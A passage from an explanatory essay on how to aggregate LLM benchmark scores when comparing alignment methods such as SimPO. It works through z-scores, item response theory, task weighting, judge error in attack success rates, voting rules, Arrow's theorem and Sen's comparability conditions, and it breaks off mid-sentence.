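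A z-score is a model's score minus the average of all the compared models on that benchmark, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely their scores vary). This gives every benchmark the same spread, so a small change counts heavily on a benchmark where the models score alike. For the ten Llama-3-Base models in the SimPO comparison, including the starting model, the standard deviation is 8.09 points on GSM8K and only 0.29 on MMLU. SimPO's loss of 14.78 points on GSM8K, a third of the mathematics score, therefore comes to 1.8 standard deviations, while its barely noticeable loss of 0.88 points on MMLU comes to 3.1.

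| Rescaling | SimPO's change on GSM8K | SimPO's change in the mean | SimPO's place among the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.78 points | +1.11 points | 8th |
| Chance correction | −14.78 points | +1.67 points | 5th |
| Share of headroom | −27.5% | +3.9% | 8th |
| z-scores, all ten models | −1.8 standard deviations | +0.86 standard deviations | 1st |
| z-scores, without IPO | −2.6 standard deviations | +0.93 standard deviations | 3rd |

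The last two rows show the worst feature of z-scores. IPO did badly on GSM8K and Winograd, which widened the spread on both and so reduced their influence. Take IPO out of the table and ORPO moves clearly into first place and SimPO drops to third, although no score of either method has changed. (With IPO included, the top three are so close that their order means little.)

GSM8K scores fell under SimPO, and multiplying them by any positive number would still show a fall. It is less certain which task had the worst drop, because that depends on the scale, and by z-scores it would be MMLU. Measuring how bad the worst drop is requires units that someone has justified, such as percentage points of users' questions answered wrongly.

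### Estimating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability together. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models. The main advantage the paper gives is that an ability estimate takes the questions' characteristics into account, whereas accuracy treats all questions equally. That should help when scores are near the maximum and a few hard questions separate strong models.

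Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar idea on whole benchmarks. Their formula is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*_b_*(*C_m_* − *D_b_*)),

where σ is the logistic curve, *C_m_* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b_* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α*_b_* controls how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because it links benchmarks through the models they share, it can compare two models that never took the same test.

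The unit and the zero are conventions, as on any interval scale. Ho and colleagues set them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a public index built on this method, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its documentation lists 41 benchmarks. Adding new models or results can slightly change the scores of old ones, so scores still depend on the pool of models, though less than z-scores do.

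The formula's bigger limitation for detecting collapses is that it gives each model a single capability estimate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture what models can do, and chose it for simplicity. If a model gains truthfulness and loses mathematics, its estimate is somewhere in between, and the loss shows up in the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores. The residuals show, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. A table of capability estimates without residuals would hide a loss in mathematics much as a mean does.

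Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four. These indices need more data; Epoch calculates a domain index only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in telling which model is better. A typical alignment comparison includes only one mathematics benchmark, which is too few to calculate a mathematics index this way.

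### Scales that don't depend on other models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that item response theory depends on the pool of AI models, which changes every few months. Their method, ADeLe, rates the questions instead. They wrote 18 rubrics, including ones for quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

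One way to measure a model's ability in one area is to keep only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level, plot the model's success rate against the demand level, and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B in natural science, that level is 4.3, and its average accuracy on those questions was 62%. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, so the measured ability would still be 4.3.

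This is the most direct answer to the problem of unequal questions, and it keeps quantitative reasoning separate from other abilities. But the levels are judgements, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth, though GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel (average rank correlation 0.86). The method also requires a model's answers to individual questions, which published comparisons of alignment methods seldom include. And averaging the 18 abilities into one number would bring back the original problem, because separate scales don't determine how much of one ability is worth how much of another.

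### Weights hidden in the choice of tasks

The choice of tasks also affects how much each ability counts in the average, just as the choice of units does. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty practically doubles its weight in their model, although the questions are the same. A plain mean has the same problem. In the SimPO comparison, the mean rose by 1.11 points, but it would have fallen by 1.16 if there had been a second mathematics benchmark with the same 14.78-point drop as the first. If the added benchmark had instead measured truthfulness and matched the existing one's gain, the mean would have risen by 2.97. With the other five benchmarks weighted equally, SimPO's mean rises only if mathematics has less than about 22% of the weight.

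Some benchmark suites unintentionally test one skill more than another. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found that weighting its 12 benchmarks equally gave pointing at objects twice the weight of spatial reasoning about video, because two benchmarks tested pointing and only one tested spatial reasoning about video. Single benchmarks can also overrepresent some subject areas. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) trimmed those areas and found that the total score changed substantially on benchmarks where models' performance was uneven.

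*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured how much the benchmarks overlap on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Meng and colleagues took their six benchmarks from the previous version. Across 4,576 models, two of the second version's six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96). Sha and Zhao use the formula (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one independent direction in the scores, to estimate how many independent things the suite measures. The formula gives 1 if all the benchmarks move together and 6 if they are unrelated and vary equally, and for this suite it gave 1.7. When the benchmarks were weighted at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

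Dropping benchmarks that look redundant is risky when the aim is to catch side effects. Two benchmarks can correlate across thousands of models because bigger models do better on both. Sha and Zhao found that scores on mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MuSR) had a correlation of about 0.5 across all the models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Models made by applying different alignment methods to one starting model are a far narrower group, so a benchmark that adds nothing to a general leaderboard could be the only one that reveals the damage a method caused.

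Reweighting is a milder adjustment because it keeps every score. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) give less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions resemble many others. To test this, they added copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of 148. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 under the new weights. When models had scores on different subsets of the benchmarks, the new weights could do worse than equal weights, but calculating the weights separately for each model prevented this. The new weights barely changed how well the ranking predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit.

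All such schemes need a measure of how similar two tasks are. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) computes weights that barely change when someone adds a near-copy of a task, but it leaves the choice of similarity measure to the user. Comparing task descriptions is a reasonable start, but it can't determine how much weight mathematics should get.

### Scores that measure different things

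Safety tests add a problem that rescaling cannot fix. Many report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to bypass a model's safety training succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare these rates when they shouldn't. They say rates should be compared only if the quantities behind them are worth comparing and the rates measure those quantities accurately.

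Published comparisons can fail the first condition because of how they count. One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. Both rates run from 0 to 1, but they describe different events. For the study's own method, a scoring model picked the most promising of 392 sampled answers to each request, while the rival had only one answer. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

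The second condition usually depends on the judge, the program or model that decides whether an answer was harmful. If a share α of the answers is truly harmful, the expected rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

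A judge's error rates may differ before and after alignment training, even when the requests and the judge stay the same, because training often changes the length and style of answers and the error rates may vary with both. Part of a measured gain in safety could then come from changes in the judge's errors, and in an average it would offset a real loss in mathematics. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, which here means for the starting model and for each method.

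## Ranking methods by votes across tasks, and Arrow's theorem

Rescaling scores before averaging them means deciding, at least implicitly, how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another. Voting rules avoid that decision. They treat each task as a voter and each alignment method as a candidate, and use only the order of the methods' scores on each task.

In the earlier example of a mathematics test and a chat rating, putting the ratings on a 100-point scale reversed the order of the means. It has no effect on a vote, because method A still wins on mathematics and method B still wins on chat. (The vote is a tie, so it doesn't settle which method is better.)

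Ranking methods by votes across tasks can make the order of two methods depend on which other methods are in the table. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid this without giving up something else people want from a ranking. A vote also ignores the size of each loss, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for a capability collapse.

### Four voting rules

Mean win rate is widely used for benchmarks. A method's win rate is the chance that it scores higher than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an open-source evaluation framework now in maintenance mode, originally ranked models this way. (CRFM is the Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

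Borda count gives each method points for its rank on each task and sums them across tasks. With *m* methods, the best on a task gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. Each point represents one rival beaten on one task, so when there are no ties, Borda count and mean win rate rank the methods in the same order.

Pairwise majority compares two methods at a time and ranks A above B if A scores higher on more tasks. A third method cannot affect that comparison.

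Kemeny consensus chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the individual tasks, where a disagreement means that the ranking and a task put a pair of methods in opposite orders. The count covers every task and every pair. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend rules based on Kemeny consensus in place of the arithmetic mean, and found them more robust in their experiments. Finding the consensus is NP-hard, so computing it exactly can be impractical with many candidates. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses Borda count as a close approximation. But ten alignment methods have only 3,628,800 possible rankings, and a laptop can check them all.

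### Arrow's theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet found a flaw in pairwise majority, which looks like the fairest of these rules. Suppose three methods rank as follows on three tasks.

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Programming | B | C | A |
| Reading | C | A | B |

Method A beats method B on mathematics and reading, B beats method C on mathematics and programming, and C beats A on programming and reading. Each comparison has a winner, by two tasks to one, but the three results form a cycle, so there is no best method.

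Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he imposed, and Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate them for models and tasks. In plain words, they are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings (universality).
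- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If one method scores higher than another on every task, it ranks higher overall (Pareto efficiency).
- No single task always gets its way regardless of the others (non-dictatorship).
- The overall order of two methods depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on any other method (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

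Each condition sounds modest. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule can meet all five.

The cycle shows why the conditions clash. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship and, as majority voting would, ranks a pair the way mathematics and programming do whenever those two tasks agree. Both tasks put B above C, so the rule must too. It must still place A relative to B and C.

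If the rule ranks A above C, it agrees with mathematics alone, because C is above A in both programming and reading. If it doesn't, it must rank B above A, since it ranks B above C. It then agrees with programming alone, because A is above B in both mathematics and reading. In either case, the rule's order for one pair matches a single task and contradicts the other two. By independence, this must happen whenever the tasks split the same way over that pair, wherever the third method ranks. A further step, using the same conditions, extends this from one pair to every pair, which makes that task a dictator.

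The argument also works without the assumption about mathematics and programming. Pareto efficiency guarantees that the rule follows all three tasks when they agree, and the same reasoning shrinks that group to two tasks or to one. With more tasks, it takes more steps but still reduces the group to one task.

Every voting rule therefore violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking, while mean win rate, Borda count and Kemeny consensus always produce one but violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

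Arrow worked only with rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. People object to averaging a mathematics score with a truthfulness score on much the same grounds, so those who turn to voting for that reason also take on Arrow's theorem. (Rules that use the size of the scores can escape it, and the next section compares some of them.)

### How a new model reorders the old ones

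Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, to which they then add a fourth.

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

A model's win rate is its number of wins divided by the product of the number of tasks and the number of models. In an example with three models and nine tasks, model 1 gets two wins on each of tasks 1 to 4 and one on each of tasks 8 and 9. That makes 10 wins and a win rate of 10/27. Model 2 also has 10/27 and model 3 has 7/27, so models 1 and 2 tie for first place.

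Adding model 4 doesn't change how the other three compare with each other on any task. But model 2 beats it on all nine tasks, while model 1 beats it on only six. Their win rates are now 19/36 and 16/36, so model 2 takes first place alone. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, which is one win too many, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Nobody would choose model 4 over model 2, which beats it on every task, but including it in the comparison determines which of the other models comes first.

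Pairwise majority does no better here, because the three original models form a cycle. Model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. Kemeny consensus breaks the cycle by overriding the narrowest result, model 3's win over model 1, and ranks the models 1, 2, 3, with or without model 4. It still violates independence, because model 3 ranks above model 1 when they are the only candidates, and adding model 2 reverses their order.

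The same thing happens with the SimPO scores. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO and KTO tie on 31 points when Borda points for the nine methods and the starting model are added up over the six tasks, with equal scores splitting the points. Removing IPO from the table puts SimPO ahead by 26 to 25, while removing ORPO instead puts KTO ahead by 29 to 28. In all three cases, SimPO and KTO each beat the other on three tasks.

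Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often such reversals occur. They tested several of the eight voting rules in their framework on the scores of 30 systems on GLUE, an older suite of language-understanding tasks. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how many additions changed the order of the first two. Over 50 runs, the order changed an average of 8.0 times under Borda count and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it.

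A system's mean score doesn't depend on its rivals. Switching from means to votes avoids the problem of combining scores in different units, but it makes every result depend on which systems are compared. The switch can also change the ranking a lot. When Rofin and colleagues replaced the mean with voting rules on GLUE, the human baseline rose by as much as 13 places, because people had the best score on several tasks.

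### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't indicate how often rankings go wrong in practice, so Zhang and Hardt devised two measures. Diversity is the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. For *n* tasks and *m* models, it is

1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)),

where *S* measures how widely the models' total ranks are spread. (Add up each model's ranks over all tasks, subtract the average total, square the differences and sum them.) If every task gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as they can be and diversity is 0. If the orders are random, the totals bunch together and diversity is close to 1.

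Sensitivity is the largest shift in the final ranking that an irrelevant change could cause. For benchmarks that rank models by votes, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose inclusion would most change their order. For benchmarks that average scores, they imagined replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. They then searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that would change the final ranking most.

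They studied seven score-based benchmarks and eleven rank-based ones, and in both groups the more diverse benchmarks were generally more sensitive. The table shows the range with three of the score-based results. The third column gives the share of model pairs whose order reversed, and the last gives the largest change in rank by any one model, as a share of the largest possible change.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Longest move |
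|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Across the score-based benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the longest move. For the rank-based benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50, and more than half of those benchmarks had a longest move of at least 0.5. Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores, which they had to estimate, may have weakened the rank-based correlations.

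These are worst cases found by a search algorithm, which for score-based benchmarks was allowed to add extreme noise, leaving as little as 1% of a task's answers intact. Narrowing the gaps between models on a task changes the mean in the same way as giving that task less weight, so the result for score-based benchmarks follows from weights mattering more when tasks disagree, as the SimPO averages already illustrated. The effect doesn't depend on extreme noise, though. With at least half of every task's answers intact, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move 45% of the possible distance.

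That leaderboard supplied the six benchmarks in the SimPO comparison. Tasks like these, which can rank methods differently, suit a researcher looking for side effects, because a suite whose tasks all gave the same ranking would be of little use for finding a loss in one ability. This variety makes the overall ranking unreliable, but when looking for side effects it seems better to give up the single ranking than the variety of tasks.

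### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, object to the first of Arrow's conditions. They argue that a benchmark rule doesn't have to handle every possible combination of rankings, because real measurements follow patterns. They looked for such patterns in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The voters in their study are different measurements of the same subject, such as accuracy, running time and answer length, so their figures don't apply directly when the voters are tasks.

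They did find the problems one would expect from Arrow's theorem. In the subject of formal logic, a version of GPT-4 beat a Qwen1.5 model on accuracy and length, the Qwen model beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. They searched sets of three models and three measurements and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They also averaged the ranks for accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to a Borda count, and added one more model to the 15 most accurate. In 44 subjects, at least one such addition reversed the order of two existing models. In world history, adding a Llama 2 model moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The Llama 2 model was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank for time.

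Both counts include a subject if even one problem occurs in it. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 3,486 combinations of a set of models and a set of measurements on all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the resulting cases.

With an odd number of voters, the result is guaranteed to be consistent if the rankings are single-peaked. This means the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. In the human aging subject, GPT-4 Turbo ranked first on accuracy, the older GPT-4 on answer length, and GPT-3.5 on running time. The line from GPT-4 Turbo through GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 fits all three rankings, and GPT-4 beats each of the others by two votes to one.

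Rankings of three candidates are single-peaked only if there is a candidate whom no voter ranks last, because the candidate in the middle of the line can never come last. In Condorcet's cycle each candidate comes last once, so no arrangement of the candidates along the line makes the rankings single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

Rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings (41%). Two other conditions also help. In 1,208 settings, every group of models could be split into two parts so that each voter ranked one part entirely above or entirely below the other. In 461 settings, no two voters disagreed about more than one pair of models. At least one of the three conditions held throughout in 1,620 settings.

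Most of this consistency comes from measurements that nearly duplicate each other. Four of the six measured accuracy and differed in how strictly the answer's wording had to match. Of the 415 settings that used only these four, 411 were single-peaked on every subject. Of the 3,071 settings that included running time or answer length, 1,015 were. Majority voting is most dependable when the measurements hardly differ, which is also when it is least needed.

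When the majority results form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside it. This is more honest than forcing a ranking on the models within the group.

A consistent ranking can still hide a collapse. When the starting model, ORPO and SimPO are compared on Llama-3-Base, their rankings are single-peaked because ORPO doesn't come last on any task. Readers therefore see no cycle that would signal a problem, even though one of the three has lost a third of its mathematics score.

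### How hard it is to rig a vote

Voting does protect against one kind of misleading result, a very large gain on a few tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks whose test questions a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place. They assumed that this training raises the score on each chosen task to 100% and leaves all other scores unchanged. The table gives the median of this number over all the models on each leaderboard.

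| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The assumption favours the developer, since training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and may harm other abilities. The comparison between rules is still informative. Every point gained on a task raises a model's mean score, but further gains don't raise its mean win rate once it has overtaken all its rivals on that task, so the developer has to overtake them on many other tasks too.

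Limiting each task to one vote would have helped in Sun and colleagues' comparison, where the safety-trained model's high published average came from one very large gain on WildChat. In a majority vote against the starting model, WildChat counts as one task out of ten, and the trained model loses on eight of the other nine.

HELM's developers nevertheless switched from win rates to mean scores for a leaderboard in 2025. According to Gordienko and colleagues, they did so because win rates depend on which models are compared and are sensitive to small differences in scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a later leaderboard, also reports mean scores.

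### Votes discard the size of a loss

When each task counts as one vote, the size of a gain or loss on that task doesn't affect the result. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO scores higher than the starting model (the SFT row) on ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and Winograd, and lower on MMLU and GSM8K. It wins the vote four to two, and would still do so if its GSM8K score had fallen to zero. RRHF wins and loses on the same tasks, so both methods get the same result against the starting model, although RRHF lost 2.04 points on GSM8K and SimPO lost 14.78.

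Ranking all the methods together makes matters worse. The table gives the Borda points and compares the resulting order with the order by mean.

| Method | Borda points | Place by Borda | Place by mean | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 39 | 1 | 1 | +3.72 |
| RRHF | 34 | 2 | 4 | −2.04 |
| KTO | 31 | 3 (tie) | 5 | −7.35 |
| SimPO | 31 | 3 (tie) | 8 | −14.78 |
| CPO | 30 | 5 | 3 | +0.61 |
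| DPO | 26 | 6 (tie) | 7 | −7.65 |
| SLiC-HF | 26 | 6 (tie) | 2 | +2.50 |
| R-DPO | 25 | 8 | 6 | −7.05 |
| *Starting model* | 16 | 9 | 9 | |
| IPO | 12 | 10 | 10 | −23.65 |

SimPO rises from eighth place to a tie for third under Borda count. The mean subtracts a sixth of the 14.78 points, whereas Borda count uses only SimPO's rank in mathematics, which was ninth out of ten. Had SimPO scored zero on GSM8K, it would have fallen below IPO and lost only one Borda point.

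SimPO does even better under pairwise majority, where it beats CPO, IPO and the starting model and ties with every other method in the table. The only other unbeaten method is ORPO, which has the highest mathematics score.

Rofin and colleagues question whether strength on some tasks should make up for weakness on another. They recommend their Threshold rule, which favours the system that comes last on the fewest tasks, to users who want to avoid poor results. On these scores, the rule would overlook SimPO's serious loss in mathematics because IPO did even worse there. It would penalise SimPO only for MMLU, where SimPO came last but lost just 0.88 points.

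More elaborate voting rules can have similar trouble. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, examined a rule that chooses a mixture of models which no rival beats on average. The rule works even when preferences form a cycle, and adding a copy of a model doesn't affect the other models' shares. They applied it to votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and it chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest model overall but did noticeably less well for some languages. Maximising the win rate in the worst-served language group instead produced a mixture of four models.

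Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) ranks one candidate above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. On the six tasks here, only CPO ranks above the starting model under this rule. The other eight methods each gained on some tasks and lost on others, so they stay unranked against it. The rule prevents a gain in truthfulness from cancelling a loss in mathematics, but it ignores the size of gains and losses. ORPO's loss of 0.44 points on MMLU is enough to leave it unranked, just like SimPO.

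Arrow's theorem limits rules that combine several rankings of three or more candidates into one. It doesn't apply to comparing a method with its starting model, because that comparison involves only two models and one task at a time, and it uses the size of the change. The comparison shows SimPO's loss in mathematics regardless of which other methods are in the table or how many other tasks SimPO won.

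## Means, medians and minimums compared on the same scores

A rule that uses the size of the scores can escape Arrow's theorem if scores on different tasks are comparable in some way. Means, medians, minimums and products each need a different kind of comparability. On the SimPO scores, they also lead to different conclusions about whether SimPO improved the model.

### Sen's way out of Arrow's theorem

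In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) describes the way around Arrow's impossibility result that he worked out in 1970. Arrow's rules for combining people's interests start from each person's ranking of the options, while Sen's start from numbers for how well off each person would be under each option, and from a decision about which comparisons between different people's numbers are meaningful. When this is applied to benchmarks, tasks replace people, models replace options, and scores replace the numbers.

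Sen points out that Arrow's impossibility still holds if each person's gains can be measured but not compared with anyone else's. It disappears once people can say who is worse off than whom, even if they can't say by how much.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why private scales don't help. We can judge the size of a gain on such a scale only by comparing it with another gain on the same scale, which requires a third option. Arrow's independence condition forbids considering a third option when comparing two. Someone who knows only that a method lost 15 points on one test, and isn't allowed to consult other models or tests, can't tell whether 15 points is a lot.

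The table lists what each rule presupposes, along with the rescalings that never change its ranking.

| Rule | What it presupposes | Harmless rescalings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, Borda count | Nothing beyond the order on each task | Any that keep the order, chosen separately for each task |
| Sum, arithmetic mean | Comparable units: a point is worth the same on every task | Adding a different constant to each task; multiplying all tasks by one positive number |
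| Minimum, or any other fixed position | Comparable levels: a score on one task is better or worse than a score on another | Any that keep the order, if every task gets the same one |
| Product, geometric mean | A true zero on each task, but no common unit | Multiplying each task by its own positive number |
| Mean with a penalty for uneven scores | Comparable units and comparable levels | One constant and one positive multiplier for all tasks |

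The classical theorems also run in the other direction. Given a kind of comparability and a few conditions like Arrow's, they leave very few rules standing. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that comparable units and equal treatment leave only the sum. With comparable levels instead, and a condition that people who are indifferent can't affect the result, they were left with leximin, which compares the lowest scores first and moves to the next lowest if those tie. (The same conditions also allow its mirror image, which starts from the highest scores.)

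Without the condition about indifferent people, comparable levels allow a rule based on any fixed position in the ranking from worst off to best off. According to Roberts, singling out the lowest position requires a further condition, that the worse off count for at least as much as the better off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, mentions the median as another such position. With an even number of tasks, the usual median averages the two middle scores, so it also requires comparable units.

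In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) considered continuous rules that prefer whatever is better for everyone. Such a rule must multiply people's utilities, possibly with a different exponent for each person, if all the utilities are positive and each person's scale has a true zero but its own unit.

### Why comparable units lead to the mean

d'Aspremont (1994), in *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons*, gives a short proof of the theorem about sums. In benchmark terms, it rests on three conditions:

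- A model that is at least as good on every task and better on one ranks higher.
- Exchanging a model's scores between tasks makes no difference, so 70 in mathematics and 60 in reading is as good as 60 and 70.
- The order of two models stays the same if someone adds a constant to both models' scores on a task, or multiplies all scores by the same positive number.

In his example, two models each have three scores that total 40. To show that the models must tie, he repeatedly sorts each model's scores from lowest to highest and then, at each position, subtracts the smaller score from both.

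| Step | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 7, 13 | 9, 30, 1 |
| Sort | 7, 13, 20 | 1, 9, 30 |
| Subtract 1, 9, 20 | 6, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Sort | 0, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Subtract 0, 0, 6 | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Sort | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |

The second condition permits the sorting, and the third permits the subtraction because both models lose the same amount on the same task. Each round keeps the two totals equal and turns more scores into zeros, until both models have identical scores. Models with identical scores tie, and no step changed how the two models ranked, so U and V tied at the start.

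If U's total is higher than V's, a hypothetical model W can have the same total as U and beat V on every task. U ties with W by the argument above, and W beats V by the first condition, so U beats V. The ranking therefore follows the total, which is equivalent to following the mean.

It follows that no rule can ignore units altogether and meet the other two conditions, which is a version of Arrow's theorem. A rule that did both would also satisfy the third condition, so it would have to rank by the total. But ranking by the total depends on units, since multiplying the scores on a single task can reverse the order, as happened when the chat ratings went from a 10-point to a 100-point scale.

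I find the sorting step hard to accept once people become tasks.

 

Requiring scores to be interchangeable is fair when they measure people's welfare, since nobody's welfare should count for more because of their name. Fairness doesn't require equal treatment of mathematics and sentence completion, and a tutoring firm would certainly object to swapping those two scores. Without the requirement that scores be interchangeable, the theorem allows any weighted sum, and the evaluator has to choose the weights.

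The theorem also assumes comparable units. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, criticise the classical work for not specifying when such comparisons are justified. On their account, people's utilities share a unit if an extra amount of something, such as money in simple economic models, raises everyone's utility equally. Benchmarks would share a unit in this sense if an extra point on any of them meant the same number of extra user requests answered correctly, but the SimPO scores come with no measure of this.

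Rough comparisons may still be enough. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that Nero gained less than all the other Romans lost, even without an exact exchange rate between his utility and theirs. For cases like this, Roberts considers a rule that ranks two options only if their order is the same under every acceptable exchange rate.

Suppose that a point of mathematics is worth between half a point and two points on each of the other five tasks. SimPO gained a net 21.43 points on those five and lost 14.78 in mathematics, so it beats the starting model only if a mathematics point is worth less than 1.45 of the others (21.43 ÷ 14.78). The assumed range includes values on both sides of 1.45, so the two stay unranked. DPO also stays unranked, with a break-even value of 1.95. IPO falls below the starting model over the whole range, and the other six methods stay above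 it. For SimPO, reporting that the result depends on the value given to mathematics is better than reporting only the mean change of +1.11.

### SimPO under each rule

On Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues measured lower scores after SimPO training on two benchmarks. MMLU fell from the starting model's 64.88 to 64.00, and GSM8K fell from 46.32 to 31.54. The other four scores rose, with ARC going from 60.15 to 65.19, HellaSwag from 81.37 to 83.09, TruthfulQA from 45.33 to 59.46 and Winograd from 75.77 to 77.19.

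| Rule | Starting model | SimPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 373.82 ÷ 6 = 62.30 | 380.47 ÷ 6 = 63.41 | +1.11 |
| Geometric mean (sixth root of the product) | 60.80 | 60.73 | −0.07 |
| Median score | (60.15 + 64.88) ÷ 2 = 62.52 | (64.00 + 65.19) ÷ 2 = 64.60 | +2.08 |
| Median change | | (1.42 + 1.72) ÷ 2 | +1.57 |
| Lowest score | 45.33 | 31.54 | −13.79 |
| Worst drop | 46.32 (GSM8K) | 31.54 (GSM8K) | −14.78 |

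### The geometric mean and its zero

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Dividing each SimPO score by the starting score and multiplying the results gives

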